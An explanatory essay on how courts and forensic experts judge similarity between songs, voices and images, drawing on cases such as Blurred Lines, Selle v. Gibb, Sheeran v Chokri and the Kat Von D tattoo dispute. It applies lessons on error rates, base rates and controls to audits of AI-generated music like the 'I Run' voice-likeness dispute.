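# How courts and experts have judged perceptual similarity, and lessons for AI output audits

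## What courts and auditors mean by similarity

Perceptual similarity is how alike two things seem to the people who hear or see them, as opposed to how alike they are by some measurement. Courts have judged it for more than a century, because songwriters, brand owners and performers sue when someone else's song, logo or voice comes too close to theirs. People now make the same complaint about the output of generative AI. An output does imitation harm when it is too close to a protected work, brand or person, and the harm can come through copying, confusion or taking someone's identity. People who complain that an output "sounds just like her" rarely specify which kind of harm they mean.

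### One song, five questions

In October 2025 a dance track called "I Run" spread across TikTok, and many listeners thought the singer was Jorja Smith, a British vocalist who had no part in it. According to Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith's label*, the producer Harrison Walker, who releases music as Haven, sang the part and then used Suno, an AI music generator, to turn the recording into a female voice. *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* (Townsend, 2025) reports that the track had more than 1.95 billion TikTok views. Smith's record label, FAMM, sent takedown notices, streaming services removed the track in November, and it missed the UK and US charts.

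The complaint against "I Run" contains five questions:

1. How alike are the two voices? Close enough for fans to mix them up, by the press accounts, which rest on fans' reactions and on Smith's own denial ("it's not meeeee") rather than on any listening test.
2. Did one come from the other? FAMM alleges that Walker used AI to make his voice sound like Smith's. Walker and his co-producer Jacob Donaghue say they asked Suno for "soulful vocal samples" and never named Smith, as Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith’s label FAMM seeks share of royalties from viral track* reported. Even on their account, Suno could have read "soulful" and "female" as a request for something like Smith, or the likeness could be chance.
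3. Does the law protect what they share? A tone of voice is a different thing from a tune. FAMM said it would seek a share of the song's copyright if an AI trained on Smith's music had written the melody and lyrics, which is a separate claim from the one about her voice.
4. Are people misled? The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) noted that Haven promoted the track with the hashtag #JorjaSmith, and that a spokesperson described this as "just embracing that it does sound like her". So the hashtag may have done some of the misleading that listeners blame on the sound.
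5. Is it the same person? No, and neither side claims that it is.

Accounts of the dispute often treat these questions as one. Townsend says the takedown notices alleged a breach of copyright for "impersonating" Smith. The OECD's *Jorja Smith's Label Sues Over AI-Cloned Vocals in Viral Song* (2025), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, presents cloning, infringement and deception as settled facts, though the producers deny aiming at Smith and the entry cites no ruling. After the takedowns, Walker and Donaghue re-recorded the track with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and FAMM objected to that version too. That objection helps separate the questions, because without the cloned voice the dispute was mostly about the tune and the words.

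The answers can also differ in simpler cases. Two songwriters who have never heard each other's work can write the same short phrase without either copying the other. An advertiser can license a famous song and hire an unknown singer to imitate the star, leading listeners to think they hear the star. A band that openly records a cover version copies the whole song but confuses nobody. A songwriter who takes a stock chord sequence from a hit copies something the hit's owner does not own.

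### Who decides, in three fields of law

Music copyright covers the original melody and words of a song and, separately, the recording of a performance. In the United States, the owner must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the copying took enough protected expression to count. The second requirement is called substantial similarity, and some courts split it into a test for experts and a test for ordinary listeners. Independent creation is a complete defence. US law also lets people imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not duplicate the recording itself, which makes a cloned vocal hard to challenge on copyright grounds alone. Judges can end a weak case early, but if it reaches trial, a jury usually decides after hearing musicologists for each side. That Grape Juice's *Sam Smith & Normani to Face Trial Over ‘Dancing With a Stranger’* (September 2026) reported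 that the two singers must face a jury over claims that their 2019 hit copied an earlier song. In England, a judge alone would decide the same dispute.

Trademark law protects the names, logos and packaging that buyers use to identify a product's source. The central issue is likelihood of confusion, meaning whether enough of the relevant buyers would probably mistake who makes or approves the product. Copying helps prove the case, but a company that chose a confusingly similar name without knowing of the other can still lose. In the United States, a judge or jury decides, often with the help of a survey of shoppers. British and EU courts ask how the "average consumer" would see the two marks. This is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed and observant, and in practice the judge decides what that person would think.

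Rights in a voice are the least uniform of the three. Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their voice, and a judge or jury decides whether a defendant has taken it. The UK has no such right, but a British singer can claim "passing off", which applies to sellers who misrepresent their goods as someone else's. In Complete Music Update's view, the hashtag gave FAMM a passing-off argument. Platforms acted before any court did. According to FAMM, a Spotify spokesperson said the company "strictly prohibits artist impersonation" and had removed the track without paying royalties on it.

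### Telling a good judgement from a bad one

Jurors, judges, musicologists and matching software can all misjudge similarity. Forensic science, in which examiners compare fingerprints, hairs and bullets, offers a clear account of how comparisons go wrong. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in the handbook that US federal judges use, Gostin, Cabrera and colleagues' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), distinguishes validity from reliability, two words that courts often use interchangeably. Validity is whether a method measures what it claims to measure. Reliability, as statisticians use the word, is whether the method gives consistent results, both when the same examiner repeats it and when another examiner tries it. If ten listeners hear clips of two sisters, all say the voices belong to one woman, and all say so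 again a week later, their judgment is reliable in this sense but wrong.

Only someone who knows who was singing can tell whether the ten listeners were wrong. That independent knowledge is called ground truth. The dancehall singer Papa Michigan relied on it in 2026, when the distributor TuneCore flagged one of his songs as AI-made. He posted a video of the studio and the musicians who had played on the song, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). TuneCore was judging whether a machine made the song, not whom it resembled, but both kinds of verdict can be checked against a case where the answer is known. A single wrong flag doesn't show how often the method fails.

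An evaluator needs many known cases to measure a method's false match rate. If the method is tested on 200 pairs of clips, each pair by two different singers, and wrongly matches 10 of the pairs, its false match rate is 5 percent. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of declared matches that are wrong. The National Academies' forensic chapter cites an internal FBI study of 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had "associated" under the microscope. DNA testing showed that 9 of the 80 pairs, about one in nine, came from different people. The examiners' false match rate could be higher or lower than that, because it depends on how many pairs from different people they examined.

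The base rate, meaning how common a feature or a true match is before anyone runs a test, links the two quantities. In the chapter's example, the blood at a crime scene is A-positive, as is the blood of the suspect and of 30 percent of the population. In a city of a million people, 300,000 would match. It would be absurd to conclude that the suspect has only a 30 percent chance of being innocent, yet people readily make this mistake when the percentage is small enough to impress them. The base rate matters just as much for software that looks for imitations. If 20 of 1,000 AI-generated songs imitate a given singer, a method that catches 18 of them and has a false match rate of 5 percent will also flag 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about one in four, will be right.

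Controls and foils address another weakness, which is that people asked whether two things are alike tend to find that they are. A control is a comparison item without the disputed feature. IPWatchdog's *Questions to Ask to Avoid Exclusion of Trademark Surveys* (2022) quotes the standard advice from an earlier edition of the judges' handbook, that a control should share "as many characteristics with the experimental stimulus as possible" apart from the one under test. If 30 of 100 shoppers name the famous brand when shown a disputed package, and 12 of another 100 name it when shown the control, the net confusion is 18 percentage points. For "I Run", Aragon's version could serve as a control because it keeps the song and replaces the AI voice, though it is an imperfect one if Aragon was trying to match the original vocal. Playing the original to one group with the hashtag and to another without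 it would show how much of the confusion came from the marketing.

Foils are unrelated items mixed in to see whether a method can single out the right one. If 60 listeners choose among six soul singers, Smith and five others, about 10 will pick Smith by guessing alone. If 40 choose her, the likeness accounts for some of those choices. The wording of the question also matters. The handbook's chapter on surveys, the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2025), warns that people predict badly when a hypothetical is far from anything they have experienced. Asking listeners who is singing is therefore safer than asking whether they think fans would be fooled.

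### How US courts screen experts

In a US federal court the judge decides whether the jury will hear an expert at all. For most of the twentieth century the test was the one that a Washington appeals court set in *Frye v. United States* in 1923, when it kept out lie-detector evidence because the method lacked "general acceptance" among scientists. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a judge under that test as someone who could, in effect, count heads. The Supreme Court changed this in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now had to assess for themselves whether an expert's method was sound, and the Court gave them five things to consider:

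- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could test it
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards and controls for its use
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court still extended the judge's screening duty to every kind of expert. Judges therefore have to screen musicologists who compare melodies as well as chemists, though they have some freedom over which of the five factors to apply.

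Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Under the current version, which took effect on 1 December 2023 and appears in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the side that calls an expert must show the judge that four things are "more likely than not" true: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reliably applies them to the case. This burden of proof already existed, but the drafting committee spelled it out because many judges had admitted doubtful expert testimony and left the jury to weigh its flaws, which the committee called an incorrect application of the rule.

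The committee's note also addresses comparison evidence. Forensic experts whose methods are subjective should not claim absolute certainty, and the judge should get an estimate of the method's error rate where one exists. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* gives some of the history behind this passage. In it, the committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a review of forensic science for the president's science advisers, asked for a note setting standards for forensic testimony. When the reporter explained that the committee could write notes only to accompany a real amendment, Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" so that it could add the note.

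The screening is still not very strict. A judge need not examine an expert if nobody objects, and the committee observed in 2000 that exclusion was the exception. There is also an unresolved dispute over whether methods that rest on experience need validation studies. The National District Attorneys Association has argued that they do not. The president's science advisers answered that it was unclear how else anyone could find out whether such a method works. The advisers' position seems stronger, since an examiner's confidence can be tested against known answers even if nobody can say how the examiner reaches a verdict. Their argument applies with some force to a witness who says, after thirty years of listening, that one song came from another.

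In *Daubert*, the justices used "reliable" to mean trustworthy because scientifically valid, but an expert who tells a court that a method is reliable may mean only that colleagues using it get the same answer.

### What an output audit is, and why people dispute the verdicts

An output audit is a planned test of what an AI system produces, reported so that outsiders can check it. An auditor of a music generator might write 200 prompts, some naming singers and some not, generate five songs from each, and compare the 1,000 songs with a catalogue of real recordings. The auditor would then publish the prompts, the songs, the comparison method and the share of songs that were too similar to a real recording.

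Auditors have no agreed standard for "too close." One might flag every song whose similarity score passes a chosen cut-off, another might flag those that most of a listening panel attributes to a real singer, and a lawyer might flag only those that would support a claim. All three could examine "I Run" and correctly report different results, because each has answered a different one of the five questions.

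A written standard would not settle the matter either. When a US government body began to list approved standards for forensic work, three of its own scientists complained that some were "vacuous" because they required laboratories to have a standard without giving meaningful guidance on what it should contain. Members of the board that had drafted them replied that the documents were an improvement and open to revision. According to the National Academies' forensic chapter, the critics answered that judges should ask whether a standard is fit for its purpose before taking comfort that someone followed it.

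The other difficulty is establishing ground truth. Whether a system drew on a particular singer is a matter of fact, but the best evidence is in training data and prompt logs that the developer holds. Music Business Worldwide reported that the American singer Victoria Monét found the resemblance of an AI artist called Xania Monét to her "uncanny" but could not say for certain that the system had trained on her music. Likeness and confusion depend on what people hear and believe, so the nearest thing to a right answer is a well-run survey. Only a court ruling can settle whether the law protects the shared material, and courts will never rule on most outputs.

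## The Blurred Lines trial and the lay listener

US courts have divided the comparison of songs between experts and ordinary listeners since 1946, when the federal appeals court in New York decided *Arnstein v. Porter*. Ira Arnstein, a songwriter who had already lost several plagiarism suits, claimed that Cole Porter had taken "Begin the Beguine", "My Heart Belongs to Daddy" and other hits from his work, and that Porter's "stooges" had followed him and ransacked his room. The trial judge threw the case out. The appeals court thought parts of the story "fantastic" but sent the case to a jury because some of the songs were alike enough that a jury could believe Porter had copied.

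Judge Jerome Frank separated two issues. The first is whether the defendant copied at all. The owner can prove copying by showing that the defendant had a chance to hear the song and that the two songs are alike, and experts may testify about their analysis of the music. The second is whether the defendant copied so much that the taking was wrongful. Frank ruled expert analysis irrelevant to this second issue. Jurors had to decide whether Porter had taken so much of what pleases lay listeners that he had taken something belonging to Arnstein.

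Frank reasoned that copyright protects the money a songwriter earns because the public likes the songs, so the public should judge whether someone has taken what it likes. Judge Charles Clark dissented, objecting that the jury would use musical intelligence to decide whether Porter copied and then "complete ignorance" to decide whether the copying was illegal. The jury eventually found for Porter.

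The best argument for lay judgment is still Frank's, that a borrowing no ordinary listener notices is unlikely to lose the first songwriter many sales. But jurors only roughly represent a song's audience, because courts draw them from the general population and not from people who buy dance records. Frank also let experts testify about how lay listeners would react, which left room for something like a listening test, but the usual witnesses have been musicologists.

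### Two tests in the Ninth Circuit

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has its own version of this division. It uses two tests, and the copyright owner must win on both. Under the "extrinsic" test, the court filters out whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas and stock phrases, and compares the rest on objective criteria, with help from experts. A judge can end the case here if too little remains. Under the "intrinsic" test, the jury decides whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the two works substantially similar in their "total concept and feel". Experts may not help the jury decide this.

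Judge Anthony Johnstone traced the origin of this arrangement in a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). The phrase "total concept and feel" comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards in which a rival's cards had similar characters, lettering and wording. Most of these features were free to use on their own, but the court held that their combination was original and that the rival had copied it. In 1977 the court made the phrase part of a general test, in a case about whether McDonald's had taken its character Mayor McCheese from the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf*. Under this test, analysis would show whether two works shared an idea, and lay observers would judge whether they shared its expression.

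Over the following years, judges moved more and more elements, including theme and mood, into the analytical half of the test. By 1990 the court described what remained of the intrinsic test as "virtually devoid of analysis". The ban on experts stayed, even for software, so jurors in the Ninth Circuit must compare the overall impression of two computer programs without an expert to explain the code. Other appeals courts have dropped this rule for technical works.

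### What the jury heard in Williams v. Gaye

"Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke, Pharrell Williams and the rapper T.I. (Clifford Harris), was one of the biggest hits of 2013. Marvin Gaye's family said it copied Gaye's 1977 hit "Got to Give It Up". The three writers sued first, asking a court in Los Angeles to declare that they had not infringed, and the family countersued.

Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" fell under the old copyright statute, which governed until 1978. The trial judge held that the statute protected only the composition in the sheet music that Gaye's side had deposited with the Copyright Office. Someone else had transcribed that sheet music after Gaye recorded the song. Because of the ruling, the jurors never heard Gaye's recording, though they could listen to "Blurred Lines" as released. For Gaye's song, they had the experts' testimony and audio that the experts had prepared from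 the sheet music.

Judith Finell, a musicologist who testified for the family, described a "constellation" of eight similarities. They were:

- the signature phrase
- the hooks
- the hooks with backup vocals
- the main theme of "Blurred Lines", which she matched to a backup hook in Gaye's song
- the backup hooks
- the bass melodies
- the keyboard parts
- some unusual percussion choices

Ingrid Monson, a Harvard music professor, played the jury "mash-ups" that combined parts of the two songs, to show that their melodies and harmonies fit together. The writers' expert, Sandy Wilbur, compared melody, rhythm, harmony, structure and lyrics, and found no substantial similarity in any of them.

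The mash-ups were weak evidence. Many pairs of unrelated songs fit together once someone matches their key and speed, and a juror who hasn't heard a few of those pairs cannot judge how much a good fit means. Wilbur's method also had a gap, because it showed that the parts differed but not whether their combination was the same. Evidence of how common the shared features are in other songs would have helped with both problems, and the disputes over the Bee Gees and Ed Sheeran depended on how common such features were.

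In March 2015 the jury found that Williams and Thicke had infringed and awarded about $7.4 million. The judge cut this to about $5.3 million and gave the family half of the song's future songwriting and publishing income. The same jury cleared Harris and the record companies that had released the song. It may have cleared Harris because he had only added a rap verse, but jurors do not have to give reasons. The trial judge held Harris and the companies liable anyway, and the appeals court later reversed that part of the judgment because the jury had cleared them.

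The Ninth Circuit upheld the rest of the judgment in 2018, by two votes to one and mostly on procedure. The majority would not review the judge's refusal to end the case before trial, since a full trial had followed. It also would not weigh the evidence closely, because lawyers for the "Blurred Lines" writers had failed to make the motion during trial that would have preserved the point. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented. She compared the songs feature by feature and concluded that they differed in melody, harmony and rhythm. She wrote that the majority had let the Gaye family "copyright a musical style".

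In the 2018 ruling, the two judges in the majority decided whether there was enough evidence to uphold the jury's verdict, while the dissenting judge decided whether the songs were alike in a way that copyright protects. The ruling is therefore not an expert finding that "Blurred Lines" copied Gaye. Researchers have since used listeners and algorithms to assess how similar these and other songs are.

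### Sheet music and "Stairway to Heaven"

In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges confirmed that the copyright in an unpublished song registered under the old law covers only what is in the deposited copy. The trustee for the late guitarist Randy Wolfe, of the band Spirit, had claimed that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". Wolfe's copyright rested on a single page of sheet music, so the jurors at the 2016 trial heard musicians play from that page and did not hear Spirit's recording. They found that members of Led Zeppelin had had access to "Taurus" but that the two works were not substantially similar under the extrinsic test. The panel upheld the verdict.

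The larger panel also abolished a rule that had let strong evidence of access make up for weaker evidence of similarity. A defendant may have heard a song many times and still have written something quite different. The rule confused whether one work came from the other with how alike they are, which are separate questions in the "I Run" dispute.

The limit on recordings disadvantages musicians who composed by playing, because the sheet music may contain only an outline of what they wrote. But the limit also has a purpose, because the sound of a record can make listeners hear a similarity that isn't in the tune. Two experiments offer evidence on how well lay listeners can separate a tune from the sound of its recording.

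### Two experiments on lay judgment

In *An Empirical Examination of the Lay Listener Test in Music Composition Copyright Infringement* (2011), Jamie Lund played people the same melodies at different tempos, in different keys and on different instruments. These changes don't affect whether one melody copies another, but they changed the listeners' verdicts, so the arrangement could decide whether a songwriter wins or loses.

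This is a problem of validity, as defined in the first section, because listeners who are supposed to judge a composition are partly judging a performance. Keeping the original record out of court is only a partial fix, since someone still has to play the sheet music and choose a speed, a key and an instrument. In the "Blurred Lines" trial, experts working for one side or the other prepared that audio. On Lund's evidence, a court would do better to have a neutral musician record both songs in the same plain style, such as on a piano at one tempo.

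By the time jurors compare two works, they have usually heard whether the defendant copied and how the copying harmed the owner. The law expects them to ignore this and judge only the works. In *Judging Similarity* (2014), Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showed participants pairs of works and varied the information they gave about copying and harm. Participants tended to judge the same works as more similar when they had these extra facts.

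Jurors in the "Blurred Lines" case heard that Thicke had told interviewers he wanted to make something with the groove of "Got to Give It Up". He then said under oath that he had been drunk and high during those interviews and had contributed little to the writing. This was proper evidence on whether the writers had copied. But the jurors also had to judge how similar the songs were, and nobody can tell from their verdict how much Thicke's interviews influenced that judgment. A court could reduce the problem by having jurors compare the songs before they learn how the later one was made.

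Neither experiment reproduced a trial, where jurors deliberate for hours or days under a judge's instructions, so the effect on real verdicts could be smaller. It could also be larger, since lawyers spend weeks emphasizing the same facts that the researchers presented only briefly.

### The Miles Davis tattoo

The strongest recent criticism of the intrinsic test came from two judges who had to apply it in a case about a tattoo. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik took a portrait of Miles Davis holding his fingers to his lips. Sedlik had arranged the fingers, the hair and the light. In 2017 the tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg (Kat Von D) traced the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and tattooed the image on a friend's arm for free. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

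Sedlik sued. At the trial in January 2024, the jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm and found that it was not substantially similar to the photograph. They reached the same verdict on a sketch and four social media posts. A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel affirmed on 2 January 2026, because a copyright owner must win on both the extrinsic and intrinsic tests, the jury had found against Sedlik on the intrinsic test, and the court does not second-guess juries on that test. The panel cited *Williams v. Gaye* in refusing to revisit the trial judge's earlier ruling.

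Two of the three judges, Johnstone and Kim Wardlaw, wrote separately that the intrinsic test should be abandoned and that they would have found that the tattoo infringed. Wardlaw's main objection was that the test has jurors compare "total concept and feel", although the Copyright Act excludes concepts from protection. She added that an untrained observer may miss copying from one medium to another. Quoting another appeals court, she also noted the opposite risk, that jurors find it hard to rule out infringement when 90 percent of a work is copied, even if the copied part is not protected.

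Johnstone argued that the test favors defendants. A defendant can win before trial on the extrinsic test, but a copyright owner almost never can, because only a jury may decide the intrinsic test. A defendant who loses at trial can ask the appeals court to filter out the unprotected elements and overturn the verdict, while an owner who loses on the intrinsic test has nothing to appeal. The Ninth Circuit has never reversed a jury's finding of no infringement under the intrinsic test.

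"Blurred Lines" complicates this argument a little. Thicke and Williams were defendants in substance, and they still could not get the evidence against them properly reviewed, but only because their lawyers had not made the necessary motion. Sedlik's lawyers made that motion and lost anyway, so the asymmetry is real.

The verdict itself can reasonably be defended. Tushnet (2024), in a brief for a group of copyright professors, argued that a recognisable likeness is not enough to infringe. A portrait mixes creative choices with facts, such as what Miles Davis looked like, and only some of the choices belong to the photographer. In her view, Sedlik treated proof of copying as proof of infringement, two issues that Frank separated in 1946. The Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), which took no side on the verdict, pointed out that only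 the jury had seen the actual tattoo; the judges were working from pictures of it.

There is no ground truth for whether the tattoo was too similar, so the two judges' confidence that the jury erred is weaker evidence than it may appear. They know three decades of precedent that an ordinary observer does not, and they looked at different evidence from the jury. Johnstone's complaint about appeals is the stronger of the two complaints because it does not depend on who was right about the tattoo.

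### The full court takes the case

On 9 June 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the three-judge panel's January opinion and agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026). Legal Newsline reported that eleven judges would sit and that the short order gave no reasons. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reported that Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to end the intrinsic test at the argument on 29 September. The court had announced no decision by early December.

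Scholars agree more about the test than about the tattoo case. Johnstone quoted the law professor Bruce Boyden as saying that copyright scholars almost universally regard "total concept and feel" as "a horrible test for infringement". But IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), an announcement from an intellectual property institute at the University of Akron, includes in its reading list a new brief by copyright scholars supporting Von Drachenberg.

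The Supreme Court is unlikely to settle the question soon. Lim and Volokh told the justices that the appeals courts' tests for substantial similarity are "materially different" (*Brief of Amici Curiae Profs. Daryl Lim and Eugene Volokh*, 2026). Several of those courts reject the Ninth Circuit's practice of comparing works component by component. But in December 2026 the Court declined to hear a case that raised the issue (Reuters, *U.S. Supreme Court turns away ‘Top Gun*, 2026). The family of the journalist whose article inspired *Top Gun* (1986) had sued over its sequel, *Top Gun: Maverick*.

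The eleven judges have at least two alternatives to leaving the test as it is. The Motion Picture Association would keep the intrinsic test but have jurors compare the works' overall "artistic effect" or "artistic impression". It argues that a part-by-part comparison can miss what an author did with the parts. Sedlik's side proposes that a judge first rule on which elements of a work copyright protects, and that jurors then decide only whether the defendant materially copied those elements, according to Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* (2026), from a podcast that interviewed his lawyer.

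The film studios' wording would remove the conflict with the statute but fix little else, since an "artistic impression" is as hard to review as a "feel". Sedlik's proposal would do more, because a judge would give written reasons for ruling on what is protected, and an appeals court could correct the ruling. But it risks bringing back the problem the court faced in the greeting card case, where copyright protected the combination of elements but not most of the elements on their own.

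Under either proposal, a single jury would still hear the case once, with no baseline for its reaction. Lawyers could cheaply test outside the courtroom how listeners react to an unrelated song and whether different groups agree. For "Blurred Lines", they might have taken the deposited sheet music of another 1970s dance hit, had the same musicians record it in the same style as Gaye's song, and asked several groups of listeners how close each one came to "Blurred Lines". If the groups had found the unrelated song about as close as Gaye's, the likeness would have come from the genre. If the groups had disagreed with one another, a single jury's verdict would have depended as much on who sat on it as on the songs.

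## The Bee Gees and Ed Sheeran cases and how common the shared notes were

Two songs can share a phrase because one writer copied the other, because both copied something older, or because the phrase is so simple that many writers come up with it independently. To choose among these explanations, a court needs to know how often the phrase appears in other music. The best-known American case on this point involved the Bee Gees.

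### Twenty-four matching notes

In 1978 Ronald Selle, an Illinois antique dealer with a master's degree in music education, was working in his yard when a teenager next door played a cassette. Selle thought he heard his own song, according to Reynolds in *Selle v. Gibb and the Forensic Analysis of Plagiarism*. The song was "How Deep Is Your Love", a Bee Gees hit from the film *Saturday Night Fever*. Selle had written his song, "Let It End", in 1975. He testified that it came to him one morning while he was shaving, according to The Press' *In deep over ‘How Deep...'* (1983).

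The only expert at the *Selle v. Gibb* trial was Arrand Parsons, a music professor who worked mainly on classical music and had never before compared two popular songs. Parsons lined up the melodies and counted the matches, which Judge Cudahy (1984) reported. In the first eight bars, 24 notes had the same pitch and position in both songs, out of 34 notes in Selle's song and 40 in the Bee Gees'. Thirty rhythmic impulses also matched, out of 35 and 40. In the last four bars, 14 notes in each song had the same pitch, and 11 of 14 rhythmic impulses matched. Parsons told the jury that the songs "could not have been written independent of one another".

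The jury found for Selle. The trial judge overrode the verdict, and in 1984 the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed with him, for two reasons.

One issue was access to Selle's song. Selle had played it two or three times around Chicago with a small band and had sent it to eleven publishers and record companies. Eight sent it back and three never answered. In earlier cases, courts had inferred access from sales of 200,000 records, or from five weeks at number one in the United States, but not from about 10,000 copies and some national broadcasts. The Bee Gees also had a work tape from a studio near Paris, on which the brothers worked out the tune by humming and singing while a keyboard player followed. The tape doesn't seem to capture the start of the process, but Selle had no evidence to contradict it.

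The other reason was that Parsons had compared the two songs only with each other. Selle needed to show "striking similarity", a likeness that only copying could realistically explain. Cudahy wrote that this depends on more than the number of identical notes. A shared mistake, an unexpected break in the rhythm or an intricate passage is much better evidence than a plain tune. Parsons did not address how unusual the matching passages were. He also declined to say that the likeness could only have come from copying, so both songs might have drawn on something older.

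The Bee Gees' side had made a tape that mixed excerpts from the two songs with pieces by Lennon and McCartney, Beethoven and Barry Gibb, all played on the same instrument. Selle's lawyers put the tape into evidence themselves but never asked Parsons about it. The appeals court heard "at least superficial similarities" among the excerpts. Under questioning, Selle admitted that "Let It End" had something in common with several earlier Bee Gees songs, and The Press reported that he called this a coincidence. The answer was damaging because he was asking the jury to reject coincidence as the explanation for "How Deep Is Your Love".

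The court's comparison was also incomplete, because nobody counted how many notes "How Deep Is Your Love" shared with the other pieces on the tape. If two writers picked notes at random from a seven-note scale, they would match on about 5 notes out of 34. Real ballads favor the same few notes and often follow the same chords, so unrelated ballads will match more often than that. A juror who doesn't know whether they typically share 10 notes or 20 cannot tell how unusual 24 matches are.

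Selle also relied on a mistake by Maurice Gibb, who heard part of Selle's melody and identified it as "How Deep Is Your Love". Charles Cronin, in a comment on the case, pointed out that Gibb had heard only a bare outline of the tune, and that the error shows the melodies are alike but not that Gibb had heard Selle's before. This listening test had one listener and no other melodies for comparison, so Gibb might have claimed other ballads too if they had been played in the same stripped-down form.

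### One song in 500

Suppose 1 song in 500 contains a certain short phrase. A catalogue of 100,000 songs would then contain about 200 with that phrase (usually between roughly 170 and 230), even if none of the writers had ever heard another's work. Those 200 songs form 19,900 pairs, and in every pair the earlier writer could truthfully say that the later song contains their phrase.

Suppose a new hit also contains the phrase. A musicologist who shows that the hit matches one older song could show the same for the other 199. The match is useful because it narrows the possible sources from 100,000 songs to 200, but it cannot show which of the 200 was the source or rule out that the hit's writer came up with the phrase independently. Evidence of access can help identify the source. If one of the 200 was on the radio for a year and the others sold a few hundred copies each, the famous one is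 the more likely source. Selle's song was obscure, so this argument would not have helped him.

If the phrase appears in only 1 song in 100,000, the catalogue should hold about one example, and a match is much harder to explain by chance, so some matching algorithms give more weight to rare melodies. Cudahy accepted a related principle, that the weaker the evidence of access, the closer the likeness must be. That principle makes sense for deciding whether one song came from the other but, as the "Stairway to Heaven" ruling recognised, not for deciding whether the defendant took too much.

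People often make a combination of features look rarer than it is by multiplying the features' separate frequencies. Suppose that in a catalogue of 100,000 songs, 1 in 10 has a wordless chant and 1 in 50 uses a certain rising figure. Multiplying gives 1 in 500, or 200 songs with both. But if chants tend to use simple rising figures, so that 1 chant in 10 has this one, the true share is 1 in 100, or 1,000 songs.

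### "Shape of You" and "Oh Why"

This kind of reasoning mattered in the English case over Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You", the best-selling digital song in the world in 2017. Sami Chokri, who performs as Sami Switch, and Ross O'Donoghue said Sheeran had taken its "Oh I" hook from the chorus of their 2015 song "Oh Why". They complained to the society that collects royalties for British songwriters, which froze £2.2 million in payments. Sheeran and two co-writers sued to clear their names, and Zacaroli (2022), in *Sheeran v Chokri*, ruled for them after an eleven-day trial without a jury.

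Both hooks climb the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, a five-note scale common in pop, rock, folk and blues. In the key of A minor the notes are A, C, D and E. Singers in both songs repeat notes on the way up, double the tune in octaves and use words that sound almost the same. The two musicologists, Anthony Ricigliano for Sheeran and Christian Siddell for Chokri, agreed on this basic climb and disagreed about the details around it:

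- "Oh Why" has a brief extra note between the A and the C. Siddell left it out of his transcription as a feature of the performance. Zacaroli listened and heard it as part of the tune.
- "Oh Why" begins with a short rest, which puts the stress on "why", whereas "Shape of You" stresses "Oh". Siddell thought listeners would hardly notice. Zacaroli thought the stress was fundamental to the mood of Chokri's song.
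- The bass in "Shape of You" repeats the same four notes throughout. Ricigliano said that writers improvising over it would naturally land on them. Siddell answered that a bass line is not a melody, but Zacaroli sided with Ricigliano.

Both experts also looked for the shared elements in other music. Ricigliano found that Britney Spears's "(You Drive Me) Crazy" has exactly the same tune as Sheeran's hook, though not within a single bar. The guitar riff in Led Zeppelin's "Heartbreaker" is the same apart from the last note. Five earlier Sheeran songs use the four notes in the same order without repeating each note. Nobody found an earlier song with exactly these notes sung and harmonised in the same way, and Chokri's lawyer argued that the chance of two writers coming up with this combination within months of each other was one in a million.

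Zacaroli called this "no more than a starting point". People remark only on songs that are alike, so in the pairs that reach court, a coincidence or copying has already happened. He also noted that tens of thousands of new songs go online every day. At 20,000 a day, a one-in-a-million match with any particular hook would turn up about every 50 days. The figure also seems to rest on the kind of multiplication described above, since a simple chant, a simple scale and octave harmonies often go together.

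The judge gave three main reasons for finding no copying. First, Sheeran's side had recordings from the day of writing, 12 October 2016. In the earliest, at 11:46, Sheeran sings the four doubled notes to the words "heya, heya", just after saying that something "might be a bit close to the bone". Sheeran and a co-writer recalled worrying about a resemblance to "No Diggity", a 1996 hit that Sheeran had performed, and the judge accepted this. "Oh I" came about forty minutes later. Second, the same rise and fall of melody runs through the rest of "Shape of You", including parts that nobody said came from Chokri. Third, the evidence that Sheeran had ever heard "Oh Why" was speculative. The song had been on the radio twice, late at night, and had 12,914 YouTube views after more than two years.

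The recordings are the strongest of these because they show the hook changing over hours and weeks. They don't prove that the tune began in the studio, since Sheeran is already singing it in the first voice note. An innocent coincidence can also look suspicious. For example, a recording engineer had labelled some of that day's sound files "Oh Why", apparently because "Oh I" sounds like that.

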